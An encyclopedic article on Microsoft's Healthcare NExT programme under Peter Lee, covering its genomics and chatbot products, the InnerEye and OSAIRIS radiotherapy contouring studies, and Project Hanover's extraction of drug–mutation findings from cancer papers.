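# Peter Lee and Microsoft Healthcare NExT: medical AI before GPT-4

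## What Healthcare NExT was meant to do and what became of it

Healthcare NExT was a Microsoft programme to turn the company's artificial intelligence research into tools for hospitals, insurers and medical researchers. Microsoft announced it on 16 February 2017 and merged it into a larger group, Microsoft Healthcare, in June 2018. It was led by Peter Lee, a computer scientist who later became one of the best-known advocates for the medical use of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023. The programme's projects included a service for analysing genomes, a medical chatbot, software for planning radiotherapy, and a search for a blood test that could detect many diseases at once.

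### Lee and the NExT group

Lee came to health care late. He taught computer science at Carnegie Mellon University from 1987 and headed the department from 2005 to 2008, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD*. His research was in programming languages and software security. He then set up a technology office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and Microsoft hired him from there to run its research laboratory in Redmond (Microsoft, 2010).

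Lee's time at DARPA shaped how he later organised work. In a 2020 Microsoft Research podcast, he explained that universities sort researchers by field, whereas DARPA sorted them by missions whose success anyone could check. Computer vision, for example, is a field that a group can work on for fifty years, while removing the language barrier for everyone on the internet is a mission whose progress can be assessed at any time. After Satya Nadella became Microsoft's chief executive in 2014, he and Harry Shum, who ran AI and research, pressed Lee to take that idea further. This led to Microsoft Research NExT (New Experiences and Technologies).

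NExT picked its projects much as a venture capital firm does. Researchers and other employees pitched ideas, and Lee's team gave the best of them engineers, money and the structure of a small company, as he explained in Xconomy's *Microsoft’s Strategy for Finding What’s Next in Healthcare A.I* (2017). A venture firm profits by selling its stake, but the "exit strategy" at NExT, Lee told Darrow (2017) in *Microsoft Teams With Major Medical Center on Health Care Research*, was to get Microsoft's senior leaders to bet big on the new business. Microsoft's push into quantum computing and its Bot Framework, a kit for building chatbots, both came through the group. Lee conceded that missions come and go while good research needs stability, and he thought a company of Microsoft's size should have both groups built around missions and groups built for stable research.

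### Why Microsoft tried again

When Nadella asked Lee to apply the same model to health care, Microsoft already had nearly 20 years of mixed results in the field, according to Health Data Management's *Microsoft tries again in healthcare, this time with cloud, AI*. It had put its Health Solutions Group into a joint venture with General Electric, then sold its stake to GE in 2016. It had launched and withdrawn a fitness tracker, the Microsoft Band. HealthVault, its online store for personal and family health records, had opened about ten years earlier. By February 2017, HealthVault served existing users but no longer accepted new ones, Lee told Darrow.

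Lee liked to joke that Nadella had dropped him in the middle of the Pacific and told him to look for land. In the version he gave Health Data Management, other people were swimming aimlessly and more were drowning beneath them. A year into the work, he admitted in Business Insider's *How Microsoft's top scientists have built a big business in hacking healthcare* that the team had been "just floundering" for a time, and he compared his knowledge of the field to a second-year graduate student's. The team found some direction by asking how health care would be worse off if Microsoft's cloud, AI services or research laboratories disappeared.

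Lee argued for a new attempt because the customers had changed. In TWIML's *AI in Healthcare with Peter Lee*, an interview from early 2019, he said that fewer than 10 per cent of US physicians had kept electronic records fifteen years earlier and that more than 95 per cent now did. He expected hospitals to move those records from their own machines to rented servers such as Microsoft's Azure cloud, and well over 100,000 health organisations were already paying Microsoft customers. Microsoft therefore planned to sell cloud and AI services to existing health companies and avoid Microsoft-branded products that might compete with them. HealthVault had to be adapted to fit this plan, and Lee now saw its technology as a way to move data between different hospitals' record systems.

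Malay Gandhi, an investor in health start-ups, drew a different lesson. He told Health Data Management that some large technology companies were misguided in sprinkling AI over existing systems, and that the businesses themselves might need to be rebuilt around technology. Microsoft had chosen the opposite course, and its results would depend heavily on what its partners could supply, above all data.

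### The launch and its aims

The first of those partners was UPMC, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, which ran more than 25 hospitals and a health plan with three million members. Microsoft said the collaboration would begin with clinicians' productivity, which in practice meant their paperwork. Steven Shapiro, UPMC's chief medical and scientific officer, complained in the announcement that clinicians and patients too often felt they were serving the technology. Lee hoped speech recognition and language software could take over the typing.

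Lee told Xconomy in November 2017 that, by some estimates, clinicians spent 100 minutes a day entering data into forms. Microsoft wrote in February 2018 that they spent two-thirds of their time on burdensome computer systems, and a year later Lee said documentation took up 40 to 50 per cent of a doctor's working day. These figures measure different things and none came with a source, but complaints about this work were common among doctors. Those complaints led to EmpowerMD, a research project with UPMC on drafting clinical notes automatically. Microsoft also agreed to collaborate on the technology for three specialist hospitals that UPMC planned to build for $2 billion.

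The launch included four research-based projects alongside the partnership: HealthVault Insights, Microsoft Genomics, the health chatbot and InnerEye, which outlined tumours and organs on scans before radiotherapy. By November Lee was sorting the portfolio into three areas: AI that could soon help in clinical practice, with radiology as his leading example; the life sciences, especially genomics; and health data, the least exciting part of the programme and, according to Xconomy, perhaps the most important.

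Lee described the data problem as a funnel. Technology companies and hospitals were eager to sign agreements to share data, but strategic, regulatory and technical obstacles stopped most of them, and very few produced data that a researcher could use. Even willing hospitals often did not know how to share records lawfully. Microsoft responded by writing what Lee called a standard operating procedure, a set of steps that would keep a hospital out of legal trouble. Microsoft made a first version generally available in February 2018 as a "blueprint" for building applications on Azure that handle regulated health data.

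The funnel mattered so much because the programme used task-specific models, which are machine-learning systems that each do one job. To build one, a team collects examples for which the right answer is known, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. For Microsoft's eye-care model in India, developers took the records and eye images of more than 200,000 patients, used the records to find out whose sight had deteriorated, and trained the model to predict from an image whether a child was in danger of losing sight. Such a model cannot outline a tumour or answer a question about insurance. Each new job needs its own examples, training and tests, and in medicine the examples are in hospitals' records, at the top of Lee's funnel.

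Developers train a large language model, by contrast, on a very large amount of general text, mostly by having it predict what comes next, and it picks up patterns that are useful for many kinds of work. The user then describes the task in ordinary words, such as asking it to summarise a consultation or explain a test result. Nobody has to collect thousands of labelled examples first, which removes much of the obstacle Lee described in 2017. However, the output is harder to test than the eye model's, which is either right or wrong about a particular child, because a page of fluent medical prose can be mostly right and still contain an error.

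### What became of the projects

Microsoft Genomics was the programme's first product. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments. The service matched these to a reference genome and listed where the patient's DNA differed, using a standard method from the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts. It went on general sale in February 2018 with St. Jude Children's Research Hospital as its main partner. St. Jude's collaborators had by then stored half a petabyte of genomic data on Azure, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft rolls out genomics service on Azure cloud*. Microsoft called the service's results "highly concordant" with the Broad Institute's but gave no figure for the agreement. Microsoft retired the service on 6 January 2025, according to *Microsoft products retiring in 2025*, a list on the personal blog schneider.im.

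The health chatbot came from Microsoft's office in Israel. In a demonstration for the launch, a researcher told the bot that her leg hurt. It found birth control pills in her health account and a recent flight in her calendar, calculated a good chance of a blood clot, and connected her to a nurse. After a trial with a few dozen organisations, Microsoft put the bot on general sale in February 2019. It named Quest Diagnostics, Children's Healthcare of Atlanta and the Israeli provider Clalit among those with bots ready or on the way, but gave no figure for how often the bot's advice was right. Lee was still promoting it in March 2020, for call centres and for matching patients to clinical trials.

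HealthVault Insights, a research project, left much less behind. It applied machine learning to readings from fitness bands, connected scales and similar devices to help patients keep to their care plans after leaving hospital. Two partners were building on it at the launch. Microsoft mentioned neither it nor HealthVault in its announcements for the same trade conference in 2018 and 2019.

The eye-care work in India ran through a network of providers in India, the United States, Australia and Brazil. Microsoft reported in February 2018 that "over a quarter million patient trials" had taken place in India with its models. The figure seems to count patients examined, so it shows how widely the models were used, not how many people kept their sight. A year later, Lee said the technology was in use in India and still in clinical validation in more tightly regulated countries. The cardiology network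 with the Indian hospital chain Apollo began in February 2018 as a plan to develop models that estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. Microsoft gave no results for it at the time.

The project with Adaptive Biotechnologies, a Seattle company in which Microsoft also invested, was the most ambitious. T cells, which are part of the immune system, carry receptors whose DNA determines which germ or cancer each cell attacks. The partners wanted to read this DNA in about a million T cells from one millilitre of blood and infer what diseases the body was fighting. By early 2019 they had opened the research to 25,000 people and were targeting ovarian cancer, pancreatic cancer, coeliac disease, type 1 diabetes and Lyme disease. Lee told TWIML that early results on a simpler infection, cytomegalovirus, gave the team great hope, but he compared the task to filling in a spreadsheet of 10<sup>16</sup>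 columns and 10<sup>7</sup> rows. He called it still an experiment and declined to predict whether more data would keep improving the results.

Genomics and the chatbot, the two projects that reached general sale, were also the closest to Microsoft's usual business of renting out computing services for other organisations to build on. In the 2020 podcast, Lee said that detecting ovarian cancer earlier or helping radiologists do a better job was incredibly important for the world, but that such applications "are not Microsoft businesses". He pointed researchers who wanted to pursue them towards AI for Health, a philanthropic programme at the company. By Lee's distinction, the eye models and the blood test were outside Microsoft's core business.

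### Reorganisations and Lee's departure

Microsoft's leaders did commit to health care by creating a permanent group. GeekWire reported that the staff of Healthcare NExT moved into Microsoft Healthcare in June 2018, inside the AI and Research division and still under Lee. In Microsoft's *New team assembled to unlock the innovation potential in healthcare data* (2018), Lee introduced two senior recruits: Jim Weinstein, a surgeon who had run the Dartmouth-Hitchcock health system, and Joshua Mandel, a physician and software architect known for his work on open data standards. Mandel's appointment fitted a shift towards the data problem. In February 2019 Microsoft released a preview of a tool for exchanging records in FHIR, a common format for health data. A year later Lee called the subject the least sexy in his field and the most important to his group.

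Project Hanover, software that reads cancer research, had ties to Healthcare NExT, but it would be a stretch to count it among the programme's founding projects. It began in 2016, before the programme's launch, and Microsoft did not name it in the launch post of February 2017 or the update of February 2018. A year later, the company listed it in a health announcement as a Microsoft Research project. Lee spoke for it as head of Microsoft Healthcare in Microsoft's *Cancer researchers embrace AI to accelerate development of precision medicine*, while its leader, Hoifung Poon, worked in the research organisation. The chatbot team, under Hadas Bitran, also used software from Poon's group to read descriptions of clinical trials, so that patients could find a suitable trial by answering questions.

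The two lines of work later became part of the same organization. Shum left Microsoft in early 2020 and Lee became head of Microsoft Research, according to Thurrott's report from the time, *Microsoft Appoints First Chief Scientific Officer, Unifies Research Groups*. GeekWire later dated the start of Lee's tenure to September 2022. For a while, health care was the largest of the new businesses he oversaw there. By 2023 Microsoft Research had a health group called Health Futures, and Poon was its general manager, according to Microsoft Research's *Multimodal generative AI for precision health*.

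In March 2026 Lee handed Microsoft Research to Igor Tsyganskiy and became president of Microsoft Science, a role covering the physical, biological and medical sciences. He said he wanted less management and more technical work, beginning with AI simulations of patients and laboratories. Stiffler (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, that Lee had announced his departure that week. Lee, who raced karts when he was young, then told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, that he expected to join the Mercedes Formula 1 team as an AI adviser, on a one-year contract with an option for a second.

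## InnerEye: timing AI outlines for radiotherapy

InnerEye has the strongest clinical evidence of the projects in the 2017 launch. Researchers timed clinicians with and without AI outlines in two studies. Microsoft largely ran the first, in 2020, and the second took place at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, England, which had built its own device from Microsoft's code. The AI saved time in both, but the saving for head-and-neck cancer was 93 per cent in the first study and 67 per cent in the second.

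The research was several years old when Healthcare NExT adopted it. Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge had carried it out with Raj Jena, an oncologist at Addenbrooke's, and the University of Cambridge says the work began in 2012. Cambridge University Health Partners' *OSAIRIS*, an account of the hospital's device, credits the idea to Jena and Aditya Nori of Microsoft Research.

### Why contouring takes hours

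Radiotherapy kills tumour cells by damaging their DNA with beams of radiation, which also harm the healthy tissue they pass through. The treatment planner therefore needs to know exactly where the tumour and the organs at risk are. Organs at risk are nearby healthy organs that the beams should spare, such as the bladder when the target is the prostate.

That information comes from a CT scan, a stack of about 100 cross-sections of the body. A clinician draws a line around each structure on every image in which it appears. This task, called contouring or segmentation, takes between 20 minutes and three hours per patient, according to Cambridge University Hospitals' *AI cuts waiting times for cancer patients in NHS first*. In the Royal College of Radiologists surveys reported in *How long does contouring really take?*, the median was 43 minutes for breast cancer and 120 minutes for head-and-neck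 cancer, where many small organs lie close together.

Contouring also takes judgement. Soft tissues can blur into one another on a CT scan, so two experts will often put the edge of the same organ in slightly different places. This disagreement, called inter-observer variability, complicates any test of an AI system because there is no single correct outline to compare with. The usual compromise is to check whether the AI differs from the experts more than they differ from each other.

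### How InnerEye draws an outline

InnerEye drafts outlines on a CT scan for the clinician to correct. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes, called voxels, each holding a number for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. The software labels every voxel, for example as bladder, left femur or background. It uses a 3D U-Net, a type of neural network, with about 39 million adjustable numbers, according to Microsoft's *Project InnerEye evaluation shows how AI can augment and accelerate clinicians' ability*.

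The network has two halves. The first passes small filters over the grid, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge, then shrinks the grid and repeats the process. After several rounds, each remaining number summarises a large region of the body. That is enough to tell the left hip from the right, but by then the grid is too coarse to place an edge precisely. The second half enlarges the grid step by step, each time combining the coarse summary with finer detail kept from the first half. The network then scores every possible label at each voxel and assigns the one with the highest score. A clean-up step removes stray patches far from the organ, and the borders of the labelled regions become the outlines.

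Microsoft trained the network on scans that experts had already outlined. Most commercial contouring products also use a form of U-Net, according to the 2024 review *Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning*.

In the workflow Microsoft proposed, the scan goes first to the hospital's image database. A gateway removes the patient's identity and sends the scan to the cloud, where the network takes about 23 seconds to label it. The resulting outlines return to the hospital, where a clinician opens them in the usual planning software and corrects them before planning the radiation dose. This fitted Lee's view that AI would assist radiologists rather than replace them.

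### Measuring overlap

The standard way to compare two outlines is the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1, or 100 per cent, for a perfect match. It is twice the number of voxels the outlines share, divided by the sum of the voxels in each:

Dice = 2 × shared voxels ÷ (voxels in outline A + voxels in outline B)

Suppose an expert marks 100 voxels as prostate and the AI marks 120, including 88 of the expert's 100. The score is 2 × 88 ÷ (100 + 120), or 0.80.

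Dice scores are hard to compare between organs because the same error lowers the score more for a small organ. Suppose an organ is a cube 20 voxels wide, and the AI's outline has the right shape but is one voxel too far to the left. The score is 0.95. For a cube four voxels wide, the same shift gives 0.75. A high score on a large bone is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will outline the optic nerve.

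### The 2020 study

Oktay, Nanavati and colleagues (2020) reported the main test of InnerEye in *Evaluation of Deep Learning to Augment Image Guided Radiotherapy* (JAMA Network Open). They collected 519 pelvic scans and 242 head-and-neck scans from eight clinical centres in Europe, Australia, New Zealand and the Americas. Expert readers and radiation oncologists outlined 15 structures on them by hand. The team trained its models on scans from five of the centres and kept the other three for testing, because a model fitted to images from one hospital's scanners can fail on images from another's.

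The models remained accurate at hospitals that had not supplied training data. For the left femur, the mean Dice score was 98.0 per cent at those hospitals and 98.5 per cent at the ones that had. The femur is easy to outline because it is large and bone stands out clearly on CT. Microsoft noted that errors tended to occur at the top and bottom of tube-shaped structures and where two organs touch.

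To compare the models with experts, three clinicians outlined ten scans from each part of the body. The team combined their outlines by majority vote, so a voxel counted as prostate if at least two of the three had marked it that way. The models came within inter-observer variability for 13 of the 15 structures. That is a good result, but three people and ten scans give only a rough idea of how much experts differ, and the benchmark is easier to meet where experts disagree widely.

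A radiation oncologist needed a mean of 73.25 minutes to outline a head-and-neck scan from scratch. Checking and correcting the AI's outlines to a clinically acceptable standard took 4.98 minutes, 93 per cent less time. Microsoft advertised this as planning "13 times faster". Correcting the AI's prostate outlines took 3.40 minutes.

The 93 per cent figure warrants caution. It rests on ten head-and-neck scans. The clinicians worked in Microsoft's own annotation software, which had built-in drawing aids, rather than in the planning systems hospitals use. Most of the paper's authors worked for Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in the result even though it gave the code away.

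The abstract as first published also appeared, wrongly, to give 86.75 minutes as the time needed to outline a prostate scan by hand, which would have made the prostate saving about 96 per cent. The journal's correction, *Error in Abstract* (2020), appeared nine days later and assigned both manual times to head-and-neck scans, 86.75 minutes for an expert reader and 73.25 for an oncologist. The corrected abstract has no manual time for the prostate, so its 93 per cent figure applies only to the head and neck.

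### From preview to open code

By the time of the study, Microsoft had tried several ways of getting InnerEye into hospitals. It offered a preview in 2017 and announced integrations with other software in 2018. On 22 September 2020, it released the tools for building such models as open-source software, though the University of Cambridge dates the release to 2019. Hospitals that wanted to use a model in treating patients had to train it and obtain regulatory approval themselves.

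Jena's team took up the offer and used the InnerEye code and scans from consenting Addenbrooke's patients to build OSAIRIS, a device that outlines healthy organs in the head and neck and around the prostate. The NHS AI Lab, a government-funded programme, provided £500,000. In June 2023, after 18 months of testing, the hospital announced that OSAIRIS was in use there.

Microsoft has since ended the project, and its InnerEye web page lists it as archived. The code is still available to copy but is no longer maintained, so a hospital that builds on it has to find and fix any faults itself.

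### What the hospital found

Constantinou, Hoole, Wong and colleagues (2025) published the hospital's evaluation in *OSAIRIS*. They tested the device in a specific clinical workflow and argued that accuracy scores alone were a poor guide to its value. The study was not fully independent of the earlier one, because two Microsoft employees co-wrote it, along with Jena and two other clinicians who had worked on the 2020 paper.

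OSAIRIS saved 30.3 minutes (67 per cent) on a head-and-neck scan and 5.4 minutes (36 per cent) on a prostate scan. These figures imply that outlining by hand took about 45 minutes for the head and neck and 15 for the prostate. With OSAIRIS, clinicians still spent about 15 minutes on a head-and-neck scan and nearly 10 on a prostate scan.

For comparison, *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk in Head and Neck*, a 2026 study of a different system, reported that outlining ten head-and-neck organs took 21.2 minutes by hand and 9.25 minutes with AI outlines and corrections.

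| Study | Part of the body | By hand | With AI and corrections | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oktay and colleagues | Head and neck | 73 min | 5 min | 93% |
| Constantinou and colleagues | Head and neck | about 45 min | about 15 min | 67% |
| *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk in Head and Neck* | Head and neck, ten organs | 21 min | 9 min | 56% |
| Constantinou and colleagues | Prostate | about 15 min | about 10 min | 36% |

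The percentage of time saved falls as the manual job gets shorter. This would be expected if checking takes some minimum time, because a clinician has to look through every image even when the AI has made no mistakes. A long manual time therefore makes any AI tool look better, and the 73 minutes in the 2020 study was the longest of the four.

The manual times explain only part of the gap between 93 and 67 per cent. If the Addenbrooke's clinicians had also needed 73 minutes by hand, their 15 minutes of corrections would still have meant a saving of only 80 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from the corrections, which took three times as long at the hospital as in Microsoft's study. The two groups used different models, software and clinicians, and may have outlined different sets of organs, so we can't tell from the published figures which difference mattered most. The lower figure is the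 safer guide for a hospital deciding whether to buy such a tool, because it comes from a test built around clinical work.

Constantinou and colleagues also found that the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are at their worst point, predicted editing time better than the Dice score, which measures overlap. Its correlation with editing time was 0.70, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. This is probably because a thin spike on the edge of a large organ hardly changes the overlap, but a clinician still has to find it and redraw the line.

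### Errors that clinicians leave in

Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes. To test how well this works, Constantinou and colleagues ran what they called a "mystery shopping" experiment, in which they planted errors in the AI's outlines and counted how many remained after clinicians had edited the outlines. The clinicians removed 72 per cent of the errors in the head and neck scans and 81 per cent of those in the prostate scans.

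The team also found anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to a first suggestion even when it is wrong. It seemed stronger for some organs than others. Anchoring may explain some of the time saved, since clinicians can accept a doubtful line faster than they can redraw it.

In another part of the evaluation, clinicians rated outlines without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had drawn them. The colleagues' outlines, which served as the gold standard, scored no higher than the AI's. This is good evidence that clinicians find the AI's outlines usable, but weaker evidence that the outlines are correct, because the planted-error test showed that clinicians can accept an outline that contains a mistake.

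Data from routine use are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation in radiotherapy* (2025) covers 1,255 patients at one institution over the 18 months after it introduced a commercial system. The share of organs that clinicians left unedited rose from 21.5 to 40 per cent. The audit attributes the change to updated models, adjustments in local practice and fewer clinically unimportant edits. Those are good reasons to edit less, but clinicians would also edit less if they had grown to trust the system more, and only a test with known errors can distinguish between these explanations.

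### Use in the NHS

Jena hoped in 2023 to get OSAIRIS into about 60 radiotherapy centres, and the plan was to offer it at cost price to every NHS trust in England, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI cuts treatment time for cancer radiotherapy*. Regulation was an early obstacle. In August 2023 NICE, which advises the NHS on what treatments and technologies to use, listed OSAIRIS as still awaiting the safety mark it needed. Addenbrooke's could already use the device, and was doing so, because UK rules treat equipment a hospital makes for its own patients differently from equipment it supplies to others. NICE's final guidance, *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, allowed nine products into use while their makers gathered more evidence. All nine were commercial rivals to OSAIRIS, from companies such as Siemens Healthineers and RaySearch.

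Whether the software saves money depends largely on its price. According to the NICE committee's figures, the products cost between £4 and £50 per treatment plan, and a senior radiographer's time cost £65 an hour. At that rate, the 30 minutes OSAIRIS saved on a head-and-neck scan would be worth about £33, and the 5.4 minutes on a prostate scan about £6. Either saving would cover the cheapest product, but neither would cover the most expensive one unless a better-paid doctor was doing the drawing.

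AI contouring has still spread quickly. NHS England counted 39 trusts with some form of it in the summer of 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Radiotherapy* (2025), though the government did not know what share of cases they used it for. The Royal College of Radiologists' next annual census, published in June 2026, found that 81 per cent of UK cancer centres used AI for at least one purpose in 2025, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. Contouring was the main use, and 76 per cent of the centres using AI for it reported a lighter workload, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*.

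None of these figures separates OSAIRIS from the commercial products, and evidence of its use beyond Addenbrooke's is hard to find. A later hospital announcement, *Oncologist Raj becomes UK's first clinical Professor of AI in radiotherapy*, calls OSAIRIS the first cloud-based AI that the NHS developed and deployed, but names no other hospital that uses it.

### Did patients wait less?

The hospital mentioned shorter waits in the headline of its 2023 announcement. In support, it said specialists could plan treatment about two and a half times faster with OSAIRIS, which is a measure of staff time. It gave no waiting times from before or after the device arrived, and the main results of the 2025 evaluation concern editing time, errors and usability. The claim that OSAIRIS shortens waits is therefore inferred from the staff time saved.

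The UK government repeated the inference on a larger scale. In May 2024 it promised £15.5 million to bring AI to every radiotherapy department in England. Its *AI technology to help cut cancer waiting lists* described a technology that "locates cancer cells 2.5 times quicker than doctors alone". If that figure came from OSAIRIS, as seems likely, the description was wrong, because OSAIRIS outlines healthy organs.

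The inference is reasonable, since a scan can wait days until a doctor has a free hour to outline it, and a 15-minute job is easier to fit in. Hospitals using other products have measured such an effect. *AI segmentation as a quality improvement tool in radiotherapy planning* reports that the median time from scan to approved plan for one type of breast cancer treatment fell from 12 days to 7. The Royal College of Radiologists (2025) cited an audit that found a reduction of up to nine days, but said some centres had seen no benefit, possibly because of cheap tools, poor training and badly connected computer systems.

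These studies measured the time between the scan and the finished plan, which is only part of a patient's wait. In 2024, 38 per cent of patients who had radiotherapy started it within two months of an urgent referral, against a target of 85 per cent. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR 2025 clinical oncology workforce census report*, centres still reported delays to radiotherapy and cancer drug treatment, though four in five were by then using AI.

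## Project Hanover: software that reads cancer research

Project Hanover was Microsoft's attempt to build software that reads cancer research and identifies which drugs work against which mutations. Hoifung Poon's group at Microsoft Research developed it. The software helped curators at the Jackson Laboratory, a research institute based in Maine, update a cancer database roughly twice as fast. A second collaboration, in Oregon, aimed to predict drug combinations for leukaemia. The studies published from the Oregon collaboration tested drugs in the laboratory, and none shows that Hanover changed a patient's treatment.

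### Too many papers to read

Cancer starts with mutations, changes in DNA that make cells multiply out of control. Some drugs work only on tumours with a particular mutation, so doctors increasingly have a tumour's DNA sequenced before choosing a treatment. The report may list five or six mutations and a dozen possible therapies, said Susan Mockus of the Jackson Laboratory in Miseta (2020), *A New AI Collaboration Eliminates Tedious Research Reviews*. At leading cancer centres, a panel of specialists called a molecular tumour board weighs the evidence for a few patients. Poon wanted to give ordinary oncologists the same help, according to Linn, in *How Microsoft computer scientists and researchers are working to ‘solve‘ cancer*.

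The evidence is in research papers, and there are too many for anyone to read. According to Microsoft, journals publish about 4,000 biomedical papers a day, about 200 of them on cancer. Researchers describe the same finding in many different ways, so keyword searches are of limited help. The 2026 review *Empowering biological knowledgebases* notes that they still miss relevant papers and return irrelevant ones.

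Microsoft announced Hanover in September 2016. The project grew out of Literome, an earlier Microsoft tool that searched papers for findings about genes. According to Bass (2016), in *Microsoft develops AI project to help find cancer treatments*, the name refers to the home town of Dartmouth College, which hosted a famous AI workshop in 1956.

### Training without hand-made labels

Machine reading is the use of software to extract structured facts from text. Hanover looked for facts that linked a drug, a gene and a mutation in that gene. For example, tumours with the L858R mutation in the EGFR gene can respond to the drug gefitinib.

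The usual way to train such software is to have experts label thousands of passages by hand, which is slow and expensive. Poon's group used distant supervision, which takes the labels from a database experts have already compiled.

The software first finds the drugs, genes and mutations named in about a million papers, then checks the combinations against the database. Suppose the database links gefitinib, EGFR and L858R. When all three names occur within three consecutive sentences, the software labels the passage as an example of a drug response. For counterexamples, it randomly picks an equal number of passages that name a drug, a gene and a mutation with no link in the database. The team trains a model to distinguish the two groups by their wording, then runs it on all the papers to find links that the database lacks.

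Many of the labels are wrong. A passage reporting that patients with L858R improved on gefitinib gets the same label as one that only mentions that a clinic tests for L858R before prescribing the drug. A negative example may describe a real drug response that nobody has added to the database. The method can still work because phrases that report a response should be more common among the positive examples, and the software can produce thousands of examples with almost no manual work.

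### Facts spread over several sentences

Earlier systems of this kind looked for facts stated in a single sentence. That works for celebrity news because some article will usually put the whole fact in one sentence. Poon told Microsoft that a new medical finding may appear in only one paper, and missing it could be a matter of life or death for a patient.

The gefitinib example comes from such a passage in *Cross-Sentence N-ary Relation Extraction with Graph LSTMs* (Peng, Poon and colleagues, 2017). According to one sentence, ten patients had the mutation, which the paper prints as L858E. According to the next, all the patients received gefitinib and partly responded. A reader has to combine the two to learn that the drug worked on tumours with that mutation.

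Quirk and Poon (2016), in *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction beyond the Sentence Boundary*, had started with the simpler task of linking a drug to a gene. Their model represented a passage as a network of words joined by grammatical links and learned from the paths between the drug and the gene. They hid the two names during training so that the model couldn't just memorise the known pairs. Peng and colleagues added the mutation and used a neural network that carries information from word to word, in reading order and along the grammatical links.

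| | Quirk and Poon | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fact to extract | Drug and gene | Drug, gene and mutation |
| Known facts available for training | 162 | 59 |
| Positive training examples | 87,773 | 3,462 |
| Accuracy against the automatic labels | 87.5% | 80.7% |
| Different facts extracted | 64,828 | 4,279 |
| Extractions correct when checked by hand | 57% | 64% |

The software found twice as many drug–gene pairs and three times as many triples when it read across sentences. The more elaborate neural network mattered much less, scoring only 0.6 points higher than the 80.1 per cent of a standard network that read the words in order. Song, Zhang and colleagues soon reported a better result with a different design in *N-ary Relation Extraction using Graph State LSTM* (2018).

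The accuracy figures overstate how well the software works on real papers. The automatic tests contained equal numbers of positive examples and counterexamples, but most candidates in the papers are wrong. When Quirk and Poon's reviewers checked candidates picked at random, only 23 per cent were correct. Out of 1,000 such candidates, a model that is right 87.5 per cent of the time would accept about 201 of the 230 correct ones and 96 of the 770 wrong ones. Only 68 per cent of the candidates it accepted would be correct, so the rarity of real links accounts for much of the fall from 87.5 to 57 per cent.

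The hand checks are the better guide, though they covered only 150 passages at each confidence level. When Peng and colleagues kept only the triples that the model rated at least 90 per cent probable, the share of correct extractions rose to 75 per cent, but the number of triples fell to 1,461. The reviewers judged only whether the passage stated the link, so an extraction counted as correct even if the paper was wrong.

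A quarter to a third of the software's findings were wrong, so it could not safely advise doctors directly. Peng and colleagues instead proposed that it suggest facts for human curators to check.

### A language model trained only on medicine

In 2020 Poon's group turned to the language model underlying such software. The standard choice was BERT, which Google had trained on Wikipedia and books by hiding some words and having the model predict them. Developers then trained it further on labelled examples for each task. Medical versions such as BioBERT started from the general model and continued training on biomedical papers, on the assumption that more text of any kind would help.

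Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) challenged that assumption in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*. They argued that general text helps when a field has little text of its own, but PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, held more than 30 million abstracts. They trained a new model, PubMedBERT, from scratch on 14 million of them.

Starting from scratch also gave PubMedBERT a medical vocabulary. BERT splits words outside its vocabulary into fragments, so it split "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into na-lo-xon-e. The fragments have no medical meaning, and the model has to use some of its capacity to put them back together. PubMedBERT's vocabulary included "naloxone" as a single unit.

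The team compared the models on BLURB, a benchmark it assembled from 13 public datasets. The datasets cover six kinds of task, such as finding disease names, identifying interactions between drugs, and answering questions about an abstract. The overall score is the average of the scores for the six kinds of task.

| Model | Text used for training | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | PubMed abstracts only | 81.16 |
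| BioBERT | Wikipedia and books, then PubMed | 80.34 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB of text from the web | 76.46 |
| BERT | Wikipedia and books | 76.11 |

PubMedBERT's five-point lead over BERT is good evidence that training on medical text helps. RoBERTa was trained on more than seven times as much text as PubMedBERT, yet scored hardly better than BERT. On relation extraction, the task most like Hanover's, PubMedBERT averaged 81.2 and BERT 77.4.

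The evidence that general text does harm is weaker. PubMedBERT led BioBERT by only 0.8 points, and more than half of that lead came from a sentence-similarity task with only 20 pairs in its test set. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, BioBERT scored 60.2 to PubMedBERT's 55.8, although Gu and colleagues cautioned that results on this small dataset varied a good deal between runs.

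These scores predate GPT-4, which did well on medical tests without special medical training, whereas PubMedBERT needed labelled examples for each new task. By 2023 Poon's group was using large language models to match cancer patients to clinical trials, according to the publications listed in Microsoft Research's *Hoifung Poon*.

Database curators have made the same change. *The Cancer Epitope Database and Analysis Resource (CEDAR)* describes a database of molecular targets the immune system recognises on cancer cells. Its staff had worked with language researchers since 2006, but found the older tools did not process figures and tables, which contained much of the information. Their new system uses a model that can interpret images as well as text.

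### Faster curation at the Jackson Laboratory

Hanover had its main practical test at the Jackson Laboratory, which runs the Clinical Knowledgebase, a database of cancer mutations, the drugs that target them and how patients responded. Oncologists can search it for treatments and clinical trials that match a patient's tumour. Hanover ranked new papers by relevance and highlighted the drug, gene and mutation in each. A curator then read the passage in context and accepted or rejected the finding, which Poon said took a couple of minutes.

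In an early comparison for one drug, a curator working by hand spent almost eight hours sorting through 823 papers and found two relevant patient responses, according to Miseta. Hanover narrowed the search to 43 papers and found 22 responses in seconds. The comparison covered only that drug, and Hanover's time did not include the checking a curator would need to do.

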